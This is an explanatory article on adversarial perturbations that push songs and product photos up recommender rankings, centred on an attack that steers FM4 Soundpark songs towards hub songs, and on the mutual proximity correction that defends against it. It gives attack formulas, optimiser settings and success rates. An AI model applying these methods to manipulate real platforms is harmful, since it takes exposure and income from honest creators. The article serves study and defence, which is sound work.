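# Imperceptible changes to music and images that raise an item's rank in recommender systems

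## How recommenders use sound and images, and how a small change can move a rank

A recommender system chooses which few songs, products or videos, from a catalogue too large to browse, each user sees first. Most rely on records of who played, clicked or bought what. Many also use the sound of a song or the look of a product in its photo. These audio and image files often come from outside the platform. Cohen, Sar Shalom and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Black-Box Attack Model for Visually-Aware Recommender Systems* that Amazon lets sellers upload their own product photos and YouTube lets creators upload their own thumbnails. People who profit from a high rank therefore supply some of the data used to decide it.

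An adversarial perturbation is a small change to a file, computed to alter what a machine learning system does with it. Researchers first studied such changes in image classifiers, which can mislabel a photo that looks untouched to a person. By 2021 they had applied the same technique to recommenders. Prinz, Flexer and Widmer (2021), in *On End-to-End White-Box Adversarial Attacks in Music Information Retrieval*, attacked a real-world music recommender to boost play counts artificially. Liu and Larson (2021), in *Adversarial Item Promotion*, altered product photos so that new items climbed in rankings built from Amazon and Tradesy shopping data.

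### From a song to a ranked list

The simplest route from an audio file to a recommendation has only a few steps, and Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Pretrained Audio Representations Help Music Recommendation?*, write it out in formulas. The system takes the song's waveform, the long list of amplitude samples that makes up the recording, and passes it through an audio encoder, a neural network that its makers have already trained on large amounts of sound. The encoder produces a set of numbers for each short stretch of the song. Pooling averages these into one list for the whole song, and a last step scales that list to length 1:

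zᵢ = norm(pool(encoder(waveformᵢ)))

The procedure is a feature extractor, and zᵢ is the song's feature vector. This vector contains 512 or 768 numbers in the six encoders that Li and colleagues compared.

To rank songs for a user u, the system averages the feature vectors of the songs in that user's listening history and scales the average to length 1. Call the result qᵤ. The score of song i is then a dot product, the sum of the two vectors' entries multiplied pair by pair:

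score(u, i) = qᵤ · zᵢ

Because both vectors have length 1, this equals the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The system drops the songs the user has played recently, sorts the rest by score and shows the top of the list. Song i gets a score even if nobody has played it.

A feature extractor can be much simpler than a large neural network. *Adopting State-of-the-Art Pretrained Audio Representations for Music Recommender Systems* (Tamm and Aljanaki, 2026) reviews 45 papers on music recommendation that used audio. The early ones relied on handcrafted features, mainly mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs), which describe the timbre of a sound in frames of roughly 20 to 200 milliseconds. The system then summarises the frames, for instance by their mean and variance. From 2013, more and more papers used spectrograms,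 which are images of a sound's frequencies over time, and fed them to networks of the type used for images. All of these features are calculated from the samples in the audio file, so changing the samples changes the feature vector and therefore the score.

Some systems use no information about the user and list the songs whose features are closest to those of the song now playing. In these systems, a few songs, known as hubs, are among the nearest neighbours of very many others. *Defending a Music Recommender Against Hubness-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) deals with attacks that exploited this.

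### Behaviour alone, and the items it cannot place

A recommender can also work without the audio or image file. The classic method, matrix factorisation, gives every user and every item a short vector of numbers and adjusts these vectors in training until the dot products are high for recorded user-item pairs. The calculation doesn't use an item's sound or image, so perturbing the file can't change its rank. The method works poorly for cold-start items, which have few or no recorded interactions, because training has almost no data for setting their vectors.

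Cold items are common. *VBPR* (He and McAuley, 2015) defines a cold item as one with fewer than five positive interactions in the training data. These items made up around 60% of the test set in the paper's two Amazon clothing categories and 80% at Tradesy, a second-hand clothing site where many listings are one of a kind.

In a control experiment, Li and colleagues replaced the audio vectors with random numbers, which shows how much the content matters when a system has plenty of listening data. They measured how often the next song a user played appeared among the system's top 50, in a catalogue of 4,996 songs. With the cosine ranking above, the rate was 2.8% with vectors from an encoder called Music2Vec and 0.8% with random vectors of the same size. They then gave the same vectors to SASRec, a model of listening sequences, as starting values that training on listening records could change.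 The rate was then 46.8% with the Music2Vec vectors and 45.7% with the random ones, so nearly all of SASRec's accuracy came from the listening records. A musician who alters the audio of an established song therefore has little to gain from a system like SASRec, and much more to gain from one that ranks songs directly by sound or has no listening data yet.

Liu and Larson add a practical reason to look at new items. A platform can block the attack on established products by stopping merchants from changing a photo once the product has begun to collect clicks. But this rule cannot stop a merchant from using an altered photo when first uploading a product, a stage every product goes through.

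### From a product photo to a ranked list

Liu and Larson experiment on a two-stage recommender system like those used in industry. In the first stage, a recommender that relies only on user behaviour picks 1,000 candidate products for each user. A new product would never pass this stage because no user has interacted with it yet, so the platform adds it to the candidates to give it a chance to attract clicks. In the second stage, a visually-aware recommender, which takes features of the item images into account, scores and sorts all the candidates.

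That second-stage ranker can be very simple. AlexRank, one of the three in the study, runs each photo through AlexNet, an image classification network, and uses the output of one of its last layers as the photo's feature vector. It then scores a product by how close its vector is, on average, to those of the products the user has interacted with.

VBPR, short for Visual Bayesian Personalized Ranking, combines the photo with behaviour. He and McAuley's score for user u and item i is

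score(u, i) = α + βᵤ + βᵢ + γᵤ · γᵢ + θᵤ · (E fᵢ) + β′ · fᵢ

The first two terms, a global constant and a bias for the user, are the same for every item a user might see, so they do not affect the order. The item bias βᵢ captures how popular the item is in general. The product γᵤ · γᵢ is ordinary matrix factorisation, learned from behaviour. The image is represented by fᵢ, a list of 4,096 features from a network trained to classify 1.2 million photos. The matrix E, which VBPR learns from users' behaviour, condenses these features into about 20 numbers that describe the item's style, and θᵤ records how strongly user u is drawn to each aspect of style. The last term measures how much the item's appearance appeals to users overall.

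Training takes an item i that user u interacted with and an item j that the user did not, and adjusts the parameters to increase ln σ(score(u, i) − score(u, j)), where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. The image network stays fixed. For a cold item, the behavioural terms βᵢ and γᵢ carry little information, so the score depends mostly on the photo.

Photos help a recommender rank cold items more accurately. He and McAuley measured this with AUC, the probability that an item the user chose scores higher than one the user did not, where guessing would give 0.5. For cold items at Tradesy, adding the image terms raised AUC from 0.52 to 0.76. The gain was smaller for cold women's clothing on Amazon (0.53 to 0.68) and smallest for cold mobile phones and accessories (0.53 to 0.61), where looks presumably matter less. A shop that dropped photos to prevent manipulation would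 therefore lose a good deal of accuracy on the items it finds hardest to rank. *Leveraging Artist Catalogs for Cold-Start Music Recommendation* (2026) still used VBPR as a baseline, for songs.

Kang, Fang and colleagues (2017), in *Visually-Aware Fashion Recommendation and Design with Generative Image Models*, objected that VBPR's image features come from a network built for another job, telling objects apart. Their model, DVBPR, trains the image network and the user vectors together, end to end, on the shopping data. The score shrinks to

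score(u, i) = θᵤ · Φ(Xᵢ)

where Xᵢ is the photo, at 224 by 224 pixels in three colours, and Φ is an eight-layer network that turns it directly into a style vector. Kang and colleagues left out the item bias and the behavioural item vector because accuracy improved without them. For an attacker this cuts both ways. In DVBPR an item's rank depends on nothing except its photo, so a successful change to the photo meets no resistance from the item's sales record. On the other hand Φ belongs to the company that trained it, whereas the network behind a VBPR-style system is often a public download.

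### Finding the change that raises the score

Once the model is fixed, an item's score is a function of the pixel values in its photo. The gradient of that function gives, for each pixel value, the rate at which the score would rise if that value increased slightly. Engineers compute gradients during training, using a procedure called backpropagation, to find out how to adjust a model's parameters. Cohen and colleagues explain that the attacker uses the same procedure but keeps the parameters fixed and adjusts the input.

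In VBPR, the score is a weighted sum of the image features, so its gradient with respect to those features is the weights, Eᵀθᵤ + β′. Backpropagation then carries this gradient through the more complex image network to the pixels. To promote an item to all users at once, the attacker uses the gradient of the sum of their scores. An attacker who cannot see the user vectors can instead change the image so that its features move closer to those of a popular product, called the hook item.

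Tiny changes to many pixel values can add up to a large change in a score. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains this with a simple model in which the score is a weighted sum of the pixel values. Moving every value by ε, up where its weight is positive and down where its weight is negative, raises the score by ε · m · n, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of values. The change in the score therefore grows with n, even though no pixel value changes by more than ε.

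A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values, each a whole number from 0 to 255. Suppose that changing any value by one unit moves the score by 0.0001, up or down depending on the direction of the change. Shifting every value by one unit, the smallest step the file format can store, in the direction that raises the score then adds about 15. Changing about 590 values by the full 255 units would have the same effect, but a person would be far more likely to see it. Random one-unit changes have a typical net effect of about 0.04 (0.0001 times the square root of 150,528), nearly 400 times less, because the gains and losses mostly cancel. A photo can therefore keep its rank despite a good deal of accidental noise and still be open to a deliberate perturbation too faint to see.

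Goodfellow and colleagues argued that real networks, though not weighted sums, behave enough like them for the explanation to apply. They showed that a change about the size of the smallest bit in the image encoding could flip the label that a large classifier gave to a photo. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption by tracing how a network's output varies along the line from an image to its altered version. The output was not linear along that line, and it bent more often there than in random directions. The arithmetic above therefore explains how small changes can add up, but it does not predict how far a given network's score will move.

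Goodfellow and colleagues' recipe needs one gradient. They wrote it for raising a classifier's error; with an item's score s in place of the error it reads

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ s(x))

Here ∇ₓ s(x) is the gradient and sign keeps only the plus or minus of each entry, so every value moves by the full ε, the perturbation budget. The method is fast, but it trusts a gradient measured at the original image to hold good for the whole distance. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, took small steps instead and measured the gradient afresh after each:

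xₜ₊₁ = Clip(xₜ + a · sign(∇ₓ s(xₜ))), starting from x₀ = x

The step size a was 1 on the 0 to 255 scale. Clip keeps every pixel value within ε of its original value and between 0 and 255. With a budget of ε = 16, the procedure ran for 20 steps.

Kurakin and colleagues tested both versions on 50,000 photos. The one-step method halved a classifier's accuracy even at the smallest budgets, but raising the budget further, up to 32, had little added effect. The iterated method did more damage with finer changes. The team kept its later experiments to budgets of 16 or less, reasoning that people see such changes as slight noise, if they notice them at all. Projected gradient descent, a close relative of the iterated method, adds random starting points. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) describes it as the standard benchmark attack.

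Audio works the same way, with samples in place of pixels. Prinz and colleagues computed their perturbations directly on the waveform, and report being the first to do so in music information retrieval, the field that analyses music by computer. Three minutes of single-channel sound at CD quality contain almost eight million samples that can be adjusted.

### What the attacker knows, and when the attack happens

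These attacks assume that the attacker can compute the gradient, which depends on what the attacker knows about the system. The US standards agency NIST classifies attacks by that knowledge (NIST, 2025). A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its architecture and training data. A black-box attacker has little or none, and can at most submit inputs and observe the outputs. Grey-box attackers fall in between and may, for example, know the feature extractor but not the rest. Papers on recommenders do not always use these terms in the same way. Cohen and colleagues call their main attack black-box, but it assumes that the attacker knows which public image network the shop uses, which would make it grey-box under NIST's definitions. White-box results are still useful because they put an upper bound on the damage.

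NIST also classifies attacks by timing. An evasion attack alters an input to a trained system, while a poisoning attack alters the data used to train it. Liu and Larson's is an evasion attack, because they kept their 1,000 cold products out of the training data and had the trained rankers score the altered photos. On a working platform, the same altered photo can serve both kinds of attack, since a photo uploaded today may be in the training data at the next update.

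An attack on content makes a small change to an item's own audio or image, and can promote the item even if every recorded click is genuine. In shilling, an older practice, the attacker instead creates fake user profiles whose ratings or purchases raise the item's rank.

### Measuring the gain and the visibility

The usual measure of success is the hit rate, HR@k, which is the share of users whose top k recommendations contain the promoted item, generally averaged over many such items. Some papers call it the exposure rate, ER@k. The baseline for comparison is the hit rate expected by chance, which is k/N if a system shuffles N items at random. Liu and Larson's final lists hold 1,002 items (the 1,000 candidates, the new product, and one product the user had interacted with, held back as a test), so the baseline for the top five is 5/1,002, or about 0.005.

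Unaltered new products did worse than a random shuffle. Their HR@5 ranged from 0.0003 to 0.0022 across three rankers and two shops, because nearly all of their competitors had already been selected for the user. The held-back products scored between 0.019 and 0.034. An attack that raises a new product's HR@5 from 0.001 to 0.005 therefore multiplies its exposure by five but still does no better than a random shuffle. Small differences can still be worth money. With the 34,244 users in the Amazon menswear data, a rise of 0.01 puts the product in front of about 340 more people.

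For audio, the common measure of how well a perturbation hides is the signal-to-noise ratio, SNR, in decibels:

SNR = 20 · log₁₀(amplitude of the original / amplitude of the perturbation)

At a signal-to-noise ratio of 40 dB, the perturbation has 1% of the original's amplitude, and at 20 dB it has 10%. A higher ratio means the noise is harder to hear, but a single ratio covers the whole recording, so a hiss that drums would mask may be audible in a quiet introduction.

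For images, many papers report structural similarity, SSIM. It compares two images one small window at a time. If the windows have mean brightness μ₁ and μ₂, variances σ₁² and σ₂², and covariance σ₁₂, then

SSIM = [(2μ₁μ₂ + c₁)(2σ₁₂ + c₂)] / [(μ₁² + μ₂² + c₁)(σ₁² + σ₂² + c₂)]

where c₁ and c₂ are small constants that keep the fraction stable. The μ terms compare brightness and the σ terms compare contrast and pattern. The score for the image is the average over all windows, and identical images get 1.

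An image can have an SSIM close to 1 and still be visibly damaged. Cohen and colleagues altered product photos step by step and measured an average SSIM of 0.965 after 10 steps, 0.942 after 20 and 0.914 after 30. Beyond 20 steps they could see noise, mostly in the background, so they set the limit at 20. Most product photos have a plain white background with no texture to hide a perturbation, so one small enough to go unnoticed in a busy photo may be visible there.

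## An attack on the song recommender of FM4 Soundpark

FM4 Soundpark is a website of the Austrian public radio station FM4, where musicians upload songs free of charge and anyone can play or download them. It opened in October 2001, and by 2013 more than 6,000 bands had joined, according to FM4 (2013). The front page listed the newest songs, so visitors mostly played those and overlooked older ones. In *FM4 Soundpark*, Gasser and Flexer (2009) describe the recommender they built to draw visitors to the older songs. They compared the songs' audio because they judged the community too small for a method based on user behaviour, and the songs had few labels beyond the one or two genres that artists could pick from a list of six. After the recommender went live on 6 May 2008, the average number of different songs that visitors downloaded each day rose from 359 to 672.

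Soundpark was a convenient target for research because a song's place in the recommendations depended only on its audio, any registered artist could submit a song, and the makers had published their method in detail. Arthur Flexer, who built the recommender with Martin Gasser, also worked on the attack with Prinz and one other researcher.

### How the recommender compares two songs

The recommender converts the central two minutes of a song to mono audio at 22,050 samples per second. It then cuts the audio into a little over 5,000 frames of 1,024 samples (about 46 milliseconds), each overlapping the next by half.

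For each frame, the system calculates 20 MFCCs, the timbre features common in early work on music recommendation. A Fourier transform measures how much energy the frame has at each frequency. The system pools these energies into bands on the mel scale, which follows human pitch perception, so the bands are narrow at low frequencies and wide at high ones. It then converts the energy of each band to decibels. These values form a curve when plotted from low bands to high, and a discrete cosine transform describes it as a sum of cosine waves. The MFCCs are the weights of the first 20 waves. They leave out the fine detail of the curve but capture its broad outline, which carries much of what people hear as timbre, such as the difference between a flute and a distorted guitar on the same note.

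Each frame is now a point in a space of 20 dimensions, and the song is a cloud of some 5,000 points. The recommender summarises the cloud with a single Gaussian, a bell curve in 20 dimensions. Its mean vector μ is the centre of the cloud, and its covariance matrix Σ describes the cloud's width and shape. *Mutual proximity graphs for improved reachability in music recommendation* (Flexer and Stevens, 2017) lists 210 numbers per song, 20 means and 190 covariances, but the 20 variances on the matrix's diagonal bring the total to 230. None of these numbers depends on the order of the frames, so melody and rhythm have little effect.

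To compare two songs p and q, the system uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly one probability distribution stands in for another. The result depends on which distribution comes first, so the system averages the two directions. For Gaussians in 20 dimensions the average simplifies to

D(p, q) = ¼ [Tr(Σₚ⁻¹Σ_q) + Tr(Σ_q⁻¹Σₚ) + (μₚ − μ_q)ᵀ(Σₚ⁻¹ + Σ_q⁻¹)(μₚ − μ_q) − 40]

where Tr adds up the diagonal of a matrix. The first two terms compare the shapes of the clouds. The third compares their centres, and a given gap counts for more if the clouds are narrow. Subtracting 40 makes D zero for identical songs. When someone plays a song, the recommender shows the five others with the smallest D.

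These recommendations matched musical style only moderately well. *Limitations of interactive music recommendation based on audio content* (Flexer, Gasser and Schnitzer, 2010) reports an average agreement of 48% between the genre labels of each song and those of its nearest neighbour. Always guessing the most common genre would have scored 29%.

### Hubs, and songs that never appear

The k-occurrence of a song is the number of other songs that have it among their k nearest neighbours. Soundpark uses a k of 5, so a song's k-occurrence is the number of other songs for which the site would recommend it. Every song has five nearest neighbours, so the average k-occurrence is exactly 5, but it varies widely from song to song. In the Soundpark work, a hub is a song with a k-occurrence above 25, five times the average, and an anti-hub is a song with a k-occurrence of zero.

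Flexer and colleagues, and later Flexer and Stevens, analysed a snapshot of 7,665 Soundpark songs. They found 291 hubs and 2,661 anti-hubs, so over a third of the catalogue would never be recommended. The largest hub was on the recommendation lists of 419 songs. Flexer and Stevens also simulated 100,000 listening sessions in which a user starts at a random song and follows random recommendations until they have heard 20 songs. Hubs made up 3.8% of the catalogue but accounted for more than 57% of the listening, while anti-hubs made up 34.7% of the catalogue and accounted for less than 2%.

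The cause is how distances behave in spaces with many dimensions. If songs are points scattered around a centre according to a bell curve, then in two dimensions most songs in a catalogue of thousands have several others very close by, and these fill their lists of neighbours. With each added dimension, the points have more room, close neighbours become rarer, and distances become more alike. The typical variation in the squared distance between two points is √(2/d) of its average, where d is the number of dimensions. That is 100% in two dimensions, 38% in 14 and 10% in 200.

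If all candidates are about equally far away, a small advantage decides which of them make the list. Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010), in *Hubs in Space*, studied this effect in detail, and Flexer and Stevens summarise their explanation: some points always lie nearer the centre of the data than others, and these are also nearer, on average, to every other point. Elementary geometry shows why. Measured from the centre, the squared distance between a song y and a candidate x is

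|x − y|² = |x|² + |y|² − 2 x · y

The term |y|² is the same for all candidates, so it does not affect their order. The product x · y depends on both songs. The term |x|² is the candidate's squared distance from the centre, and a small value helps the candidate's rank in every list. Soundpark's divergence produces hubs in the same way, although it is not a straight-line distance.

Whether harmful hubs appear depends on the intrinsic dimension, the number of directions in which the data really vary. The 200-odd numbers that describe a song are strongly related, and Flexer and Stevens estimated an intrinsic dimension of only 14. That is still high enough for harmful hubs, which earlier work had found in data with an intrinsic dimension as low as nine.

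A hub's exposure therefore comes from geometry more than from its music. Flexer and colleagues describe hubs as songs that the system rates as similar to very many others, even though they don't sound meaningfully alike, and note that different distance measures turn different songs into hubs. A musician who wants more exposure can exploit this, because a song that moves close to a hub can get onto many of the same lists.

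### Steering a song towards a hub

Prinz and colleagues adapted a method that Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner published in 2018 for speech recognition. Carlini and Wagner looked for the smallest change to a recording that would make a speech-to-text system output a sentence of the attacker's choice. Prinz and colleagues used a hub song as the target instead of a sentence.

The attack begins by finding the hub t whose Gaussian is closest to that of the song x. Trials with a random hub, or with the largest one, brought no significant improvement. The attacker then searches for a perturbation δ, one number for each audio sample, that makes the following sum as small as possible:

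L(δ) = ‖δ‖² + α · D(G(x + δ), G(t))

Here ‖δ‖² is the sum of the squared changes to the samples, G converts a waveform into its Gaussian, and D is the divergence. The first term keeps the change quiet, and the second moves the song closer to the hub. The weight α sets how much noise the attacker accepts for a given gain in closeness.

The search starts from δ = 0 and repeats the update

δ ← clip(δ − η · sign(∇L(δ)))

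where η is the step size and clip keeps every value between −ε and ε. This resembles the iterated attack on images, with the difference that the size of the perturbation is part of the quantity to minimise as well as subject to a hard limit. Prinz and colleagues ran the updates with Adam, a standard optimiser that adapts the step for each value.

The follow-up study *Defending a Music Recommender Against Hubness-Based Adversarial Attacks* gives the settings as ε = 0.1, η = 0.001 and α = 25. Audio samples in such calculations usually run from −1 to 1, so the hard limit ε allows changes of up to a tenth of full volume, which would be easy to hear. The squared term, ‖δ‖², is the main thing keeping the noise down. Suppose the perturbation changes a typical sample by 0.001, which is 40 dB below a song whose typical sample is 0.1. Summed over the 2.6 million samples in two minutes, ‖δ‖² is then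 about 2.6. With α = 25, this noise lowers the total only if it reduces the divergence by more than about 0.11.

The attacker ultimately wants a high k-occurrence, but this whole number stays the same under most tiny changes and then jumps, so it has no useful gradient. Prinz and colleagues used it to decide when to stop. Every ten steps, they compared the altered song with all the other, unaltered songs and counted how many had it among their five nearest neighbours. If the count exceeded the hub threshold, the attack had succeeded and they stopped. If it had not succeeded after 500 steps, they recorded a failure.

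Two features of the recommender make the attack easier: it compresses 2.6 million adjustable samples into 230 numbers, and it converts the energy in each frequency band to decibels. On the decibel scale, doubling the energy of an almost silent band counts as much as doubling the energy of the loudest, since both add 3 dB. Many recordings have little energy at high frequencies, so a faint hiss there can shift the MFCCs a lot. Prinz and colleagues report that the perturbations are often inaudible at around 40 dB and otherwise sound like high-frequency noise in the quieter passages of a song, probably for this reason.

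### Why the attack changes the waveform

*Deep Learning and Music Adversaries* (Kereliuk, Sturm and Larsen, 2015) describes an earlier attack on music software, which altered spectrograms to mislead neural networks that guess a song's genre from spectrogram frames. Because a spectrogram looks like an image, the attack could borrow methods from image recognition. However, many grids of numbers are not the spectrogram of any sound, a difficulty that does not arise with images because any grid of pixel values is a valid picture.

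The reason is that the frames overlap. Kereliuk and colleagues also used frames of 1,024 samples that started every 512, so each frame shared half its samples with the next. If an attacker changes the energies in one frame but not the next, the two frames may require different values for the samples they share, and no recording can contain both.

Kereliuk and colleagues added a repair step. After each update, they combined the altered energies with the timing information (the phases) of the original song, converted the result to sound, and computed a new spectrogram from that sound. This spectrogram is valid because it comes from an actual sound, but it no longer exactly matches the one the attack produced. The attack still reduced one system's accuracy on test excerpts from 49% to the level of random guessing among ten genres, at a mean signal-to-noise ratio of 23 dB. A convolutional network,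 the type common in image recognition, was more robust to the same attack, with accuracy falling from 63% to 41% at about 16 dB. Training the networks on altered examples gave them little or no protection.

The researchers wrote that the changes to the sound were "certainly perceptible", although the distortion was very minor and the pitches, rhythm, lyrics and instruments stayed the same.

Prinz and colleagues avoided the repair by writing the steps from waveform to spectrogram to MFCCs to Gaussian as one calculation that backpropagation can pass through. The gradient gives the direction in which to change each audio sample. Any list of sample values within range is playable, so the attack doesn't have to reverse any of these steps, and the noise the attacker limits is the noise in the audio a listener receives.

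### Results on 15,750 songs

The test collection contained 15,750 Soundpark songs, each at least two minutes long. Prinz and colleagues attacked every song that was not already a hub and repeated the experiment with five different hub thresholds. The SNR and k-occurrence in the table are averages over the successful attacks.

| k-occurrence needed to count as a hub | Hubs before the attack | Songs turned into hubs | Mean SNR | Mean k-occurrence |
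|---|---|---|---|---|
| above 25 | 644 | 6,381 (40.5%) | 39.1 dB | 48.5 |
| above 50 | 203 | 4,313 (27.4%) | 38.8 dB | 85.3 |
| above 75 | 83 | 3,080 (19.6%) | 38.8 dB | 119.6 |
| above 100 | 32 | 2,357 (15.0%) | 38.7 dB | 153.1 |
| above 125 | 14 | 2,244 (14.2%) | 38.5 dB | 183.0 |

At the lowest threshold, the attack turned 40.5% of the collection into hubs. It failed on 8,725 songs, or 55.4%, and the remaining 4.1% were already hubs. The songs it turned into hubs ended up on an average of 48.5 lists, nearly ten times the overall average of 5. But that is only about 0.3% of the lists in the catalogue, so a listener who starts from a random song would rarely see any particular one in the first five recommendations.

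The noise was at a similar level in all five experiments. At the mean signal-to-noise ratio of 39.1 dB, its amplitude was about 1.1% of the song's. The ratio varied between songs with a standard deviation of 5.5 dB, so for a song one standard deviation below the mean, the noise had about 2.1% of the song's amplitude.

Raising the threshold from 25 to 125 cut the success rate from 40.5% to 14.2%, but the songs that succeeded reached much higher exposure. Each attack stopped at the first check where the song was above the threshold, so 48.5 is not an upper limit. The later rows show that some of the songs in the first row would have climbed further if the search had continued.

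Many of the failed attacks still increased a song's exposure. For the threshold of 25, and excluding the 644 original hubs, Prinz and colleagues report that the attack raised the k-occurrence of 92.92% of songs that began between 1 and 25, and of 91.88% of the 5,631 songs that began at zero. These percentages most likely cover all 15,106 attacked songs, including the successes, although the paper presents them as describing songs that did not become hubs. The 5,631 songs are about 36% of the collection, which matches the usual share of anti-hubs, and in their discussion they report an increase for over 90% of all files. If so, about 87% of the failed attacks still raised the song's k-occurrence. The increase may be as small as one extra list, but even one list gives an anti-hub some exposure where it had none. Roughly 460 anti-hubs stayed at zero.

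The 40.5% figure comes from attacking songs one at a time, with the rest of the catalogue unchanged. It could not hold if all the songs were attacked at once. With five recommendation places per song, 15,750 songs provide 78,750 places, while 6,381 new hubs with an average k-occurrence of 48.5 would need about 309,000. If many musicians used the attack, they would be competing for the same places. Even a single attacker takes places from other songs. Prinz and colleagues point out that on platforms that share revenue by plays, this could take income from musicians who did nothing wrong.

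### The same method on instrument sounds

Before attacking the recommender, Prinz and colleagues tested the method, along with three others, on a neural network that recognises instruments. *End-to-End Adversarial White Box Attacks on Music Instrument Classification* (Prinz and Flexer, 2020) reported a first version of this work. The network sorted short clips into 12 classes, including accordion, gong and female singing, and got 83.5% of 200 test clips right. Clips with a single instrument are hard to attack because they contain little other sound to cover the noise.

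The Carlini and Wagner method changed the network's prediction for about 180 of the 200 clips, at a mean of 43.0 dB, lowering its accuracy to 9.4%. Random white noise of about the same strength, 42.7 dB, lowered accuracy only to 78.5%, so the damage came from the direction of the change. A variant that measured the size of the change on spectrograms changed the prediction for 196 clips at 39.5 dB.

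The one-step method worked poorly on audio. Changing the output for 179 clips took a mean signal-to-noise ratio of −24.8 dB, at which the noise had about 17 times the amplitude of the music. This left the clips too distorted to mean anything to a listener.

The article reports no white-noise result for the recommender. Any noise fills the near-silent bands that MFCCs are sensitive to, so white noise at 39 dB would also change a song's Gaussian. It seems unlikely that it would turn 40% of songs into hubs, but without this control we can't tell how much of the smaller gains, especially those of one or two lists, came from the search and how much came from simply adding noise.

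### What stood between the experiment and the live site

Prinz and colleagues measured k-occurrence, which is only loosely related to play counts, although they describe the result as artificially boosting play counts. Flexer and colleagues had examined the site's logs for 134 days in 2009, in which users played songs 432,808 times. Three songs accounted for about a fifth of all plays, while 9% of the songs in the logs had a single play. The distribution of k-occurrence is just as lopsided, but this does not prove that hubs got more plays, because popularity tends to be lopsided on any music site. Almost every song in the catalogue had at least one play, presumably including many anti-hubs. Visitors could reach these through the alphabetical list of songs, and automated programs may also have played some of them.

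The attacker needs full knowledge of the distance measure and the Gaussian of every song in the catalogue, both to find the nearest hub and to check whether the attack has worked. This would be a strong assumption on a large commercial service. It was less far-fetched at Soundpark, because both the method and the music were public. Flexer and colleagues even had to clean their logs of traces left by programs that had copied every song on the site. For less open platforms, Prinz and colleagues suggest that an attacker could query the recommender, note which songs appear most often, and alter a song to be closer to those. They did not test this, and they left for future work whether a song altered to work on one recommender would also work on another.

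Prinz and colleagues ran the attack on their own reconstruction of the recommender, using the site's music and documented procedure, and nobody uploaded an altered song to the site. There, a new song first had to pass a short editorial review, and an editor might have noticed hiss in a quiet introduction. The web player used MP3, a format that saves space by discarding sound people are unlikely to hear, so compression may well remove an inaudible perturbation. The article reports no test of whether the effect survives compression. The attack can no longer be tested on the original system. *Defending a Music Recommender Against Hubness-Based Adversarial Attacks* reports that the recommender ran in a player built with Adobe Flash and became inaccessible when Flash was discontinued. Soundpark continued without the recommender, and musicexport.at's *fm4 soundpark* page still carried the Soundpark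 team's recommendations in December 2025.

The features are also from an earlier period, when Flexer and colleagues (2010) called MFCCs with Gaussian models the de facto standard for judging musical similarity from audio. The 40.5% figure applies only to this feature set and this catalogue, although attackers can also compute gradients through newer neural encoders, and nearest-neighbour lists can have hubs with any features.

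It is also uncertain how noticeable the changes are, because Prinz and colleagues did not run a listening test. They provide sound examples but concede that SNR is not an ideal measure of what people notice. Other researchers have used models of human hearing to place the noise where the music masks it, but this attack did not.

The attack depends on steering towards a hub, so the platform could defend against it by removing hubs from the catalogue. Flexer and Stevens had already shown in 2017 that mutual proximity, a correction to the distances, removes almost all of Soundpark's hubs.

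## Correcting song distances to stop the Soundpark attack

A hub can be among the five nearest neighbours of hundreds of songs but has only five nearest neighbours itself, so most of these relationships are one-sided. Mutual proximity corrects the distances so that one-sided pairs no longer count as close. *Local and Global Scaling Reduce Hubs in Space* (Schnitzer, Flexer and colleagues, 2012) introduced it to improve search and recommendation rather than to stop attacks. *Defending a Music Recommender Against Hubness-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Katharina Hoedt, Arthur Flexer and Gerhard Widmer, 2022) tried it against the attack on Soundpark.

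### How the correction works

The mutual proximity of two songs x and y is the share of the catalogue that lies farther from both of them than they lie from each other:

MP(x, y) = (number of songs j with d(x, j) > d(x, y) and d(y, j) > d(x, y)) / n

Here d is the original distance and n is the number of songs. The value is high only if x and y are each close to the other compared with most other songs. The recommender then shows the five songs with the highest mutual proximity instead of the five with the smallest distance.

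Take an invented catalogue of eight songs and a recommender that shows one neighbour per song. Song H is at distance 5 from G and at distance 10 from each of A, B, C, D, E and F. Those six form three pairs (A and B, C and D, E and F), with a distance of 12 within a pair and 18 between songs of different pairs. G is at distance 14 from all six. H is the nearest neighbour of all seven other songs, so the recommender shows it for every one of them. The correction changes the order:

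| Pair | Distance | Songs farther from both | Mutual proximity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and H | 10 | none | 0/8 |
| A and B | 12 | C, D, E, F, G | 5/8 |
| G and H | 5 | A, B, C, D, E, F | 6/8 |

H is the closest song to A, but no song is farther from H than A is, so their mutual proximity is zero. The recommender now shows B for A, and the same happens in the other two pairs. H is now recommended only for G, so its k-occurrence falls from 7 to 1. In a real catalogue, a hub's distances to other songs vary more, so it is still recommended for the songs closest to it but no longer for many of the others.

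A simpler rule would be to keep a recommendation only if both songs are on each other's lists. Flexer and Stevens tried this on their 7,665 Soundpark songs. It removed every hub but also deleted 85% of the recommendations and left 4,566 songs with none. Simulated listening sessions, meant to last 20 songs, ended after 2.4 on average. With mutual proximity, all five places on every list were still filled, sessions lasted 19.5 songs on average, and the share of listening that went to former hubs fell from 57% to 16%.

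### The catalogue before any attack

Hoedt and colleagues worked with 5,000 Soundpark songs and kept the earlier definitions of a hub (a k-occurrence above 25) and an anti-hub (zero). This is what mutual proximity did to the catalogue with no altered songs in it:

| | Original distances | Mutual proximity |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-hubs | 1,663 | 408 |
| Hubs | 202 | 3 |
| Largest k-occurrence | 393 | 35 |
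| Retrieval accuracy | 43.7% | 47.7% |

Retrieval accuracy measures how well the genre labels of the recommended songs match those of the song being played. For each pair, it divides the number of labels the songs share by the number of distinct labels they have between them. The gain of four percentage points makes sense because hubs had been filling places on the lists of songs they did not resemble. Schnitzer and colleagues had also found, in 30 data sets of text, images, music and medical measurements, that mutual proximity often made nearest-neighbour classification more accurate where hubs were a serious problem and never caused a statistically significant loss of accuracy.

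A platform would therefore have a reason to adopt the correction even if nobody attacked it. The correction also leaves the audio features unchanged, whereas adversarial training, a common defence for neural networks, retrains the model on altered examples.

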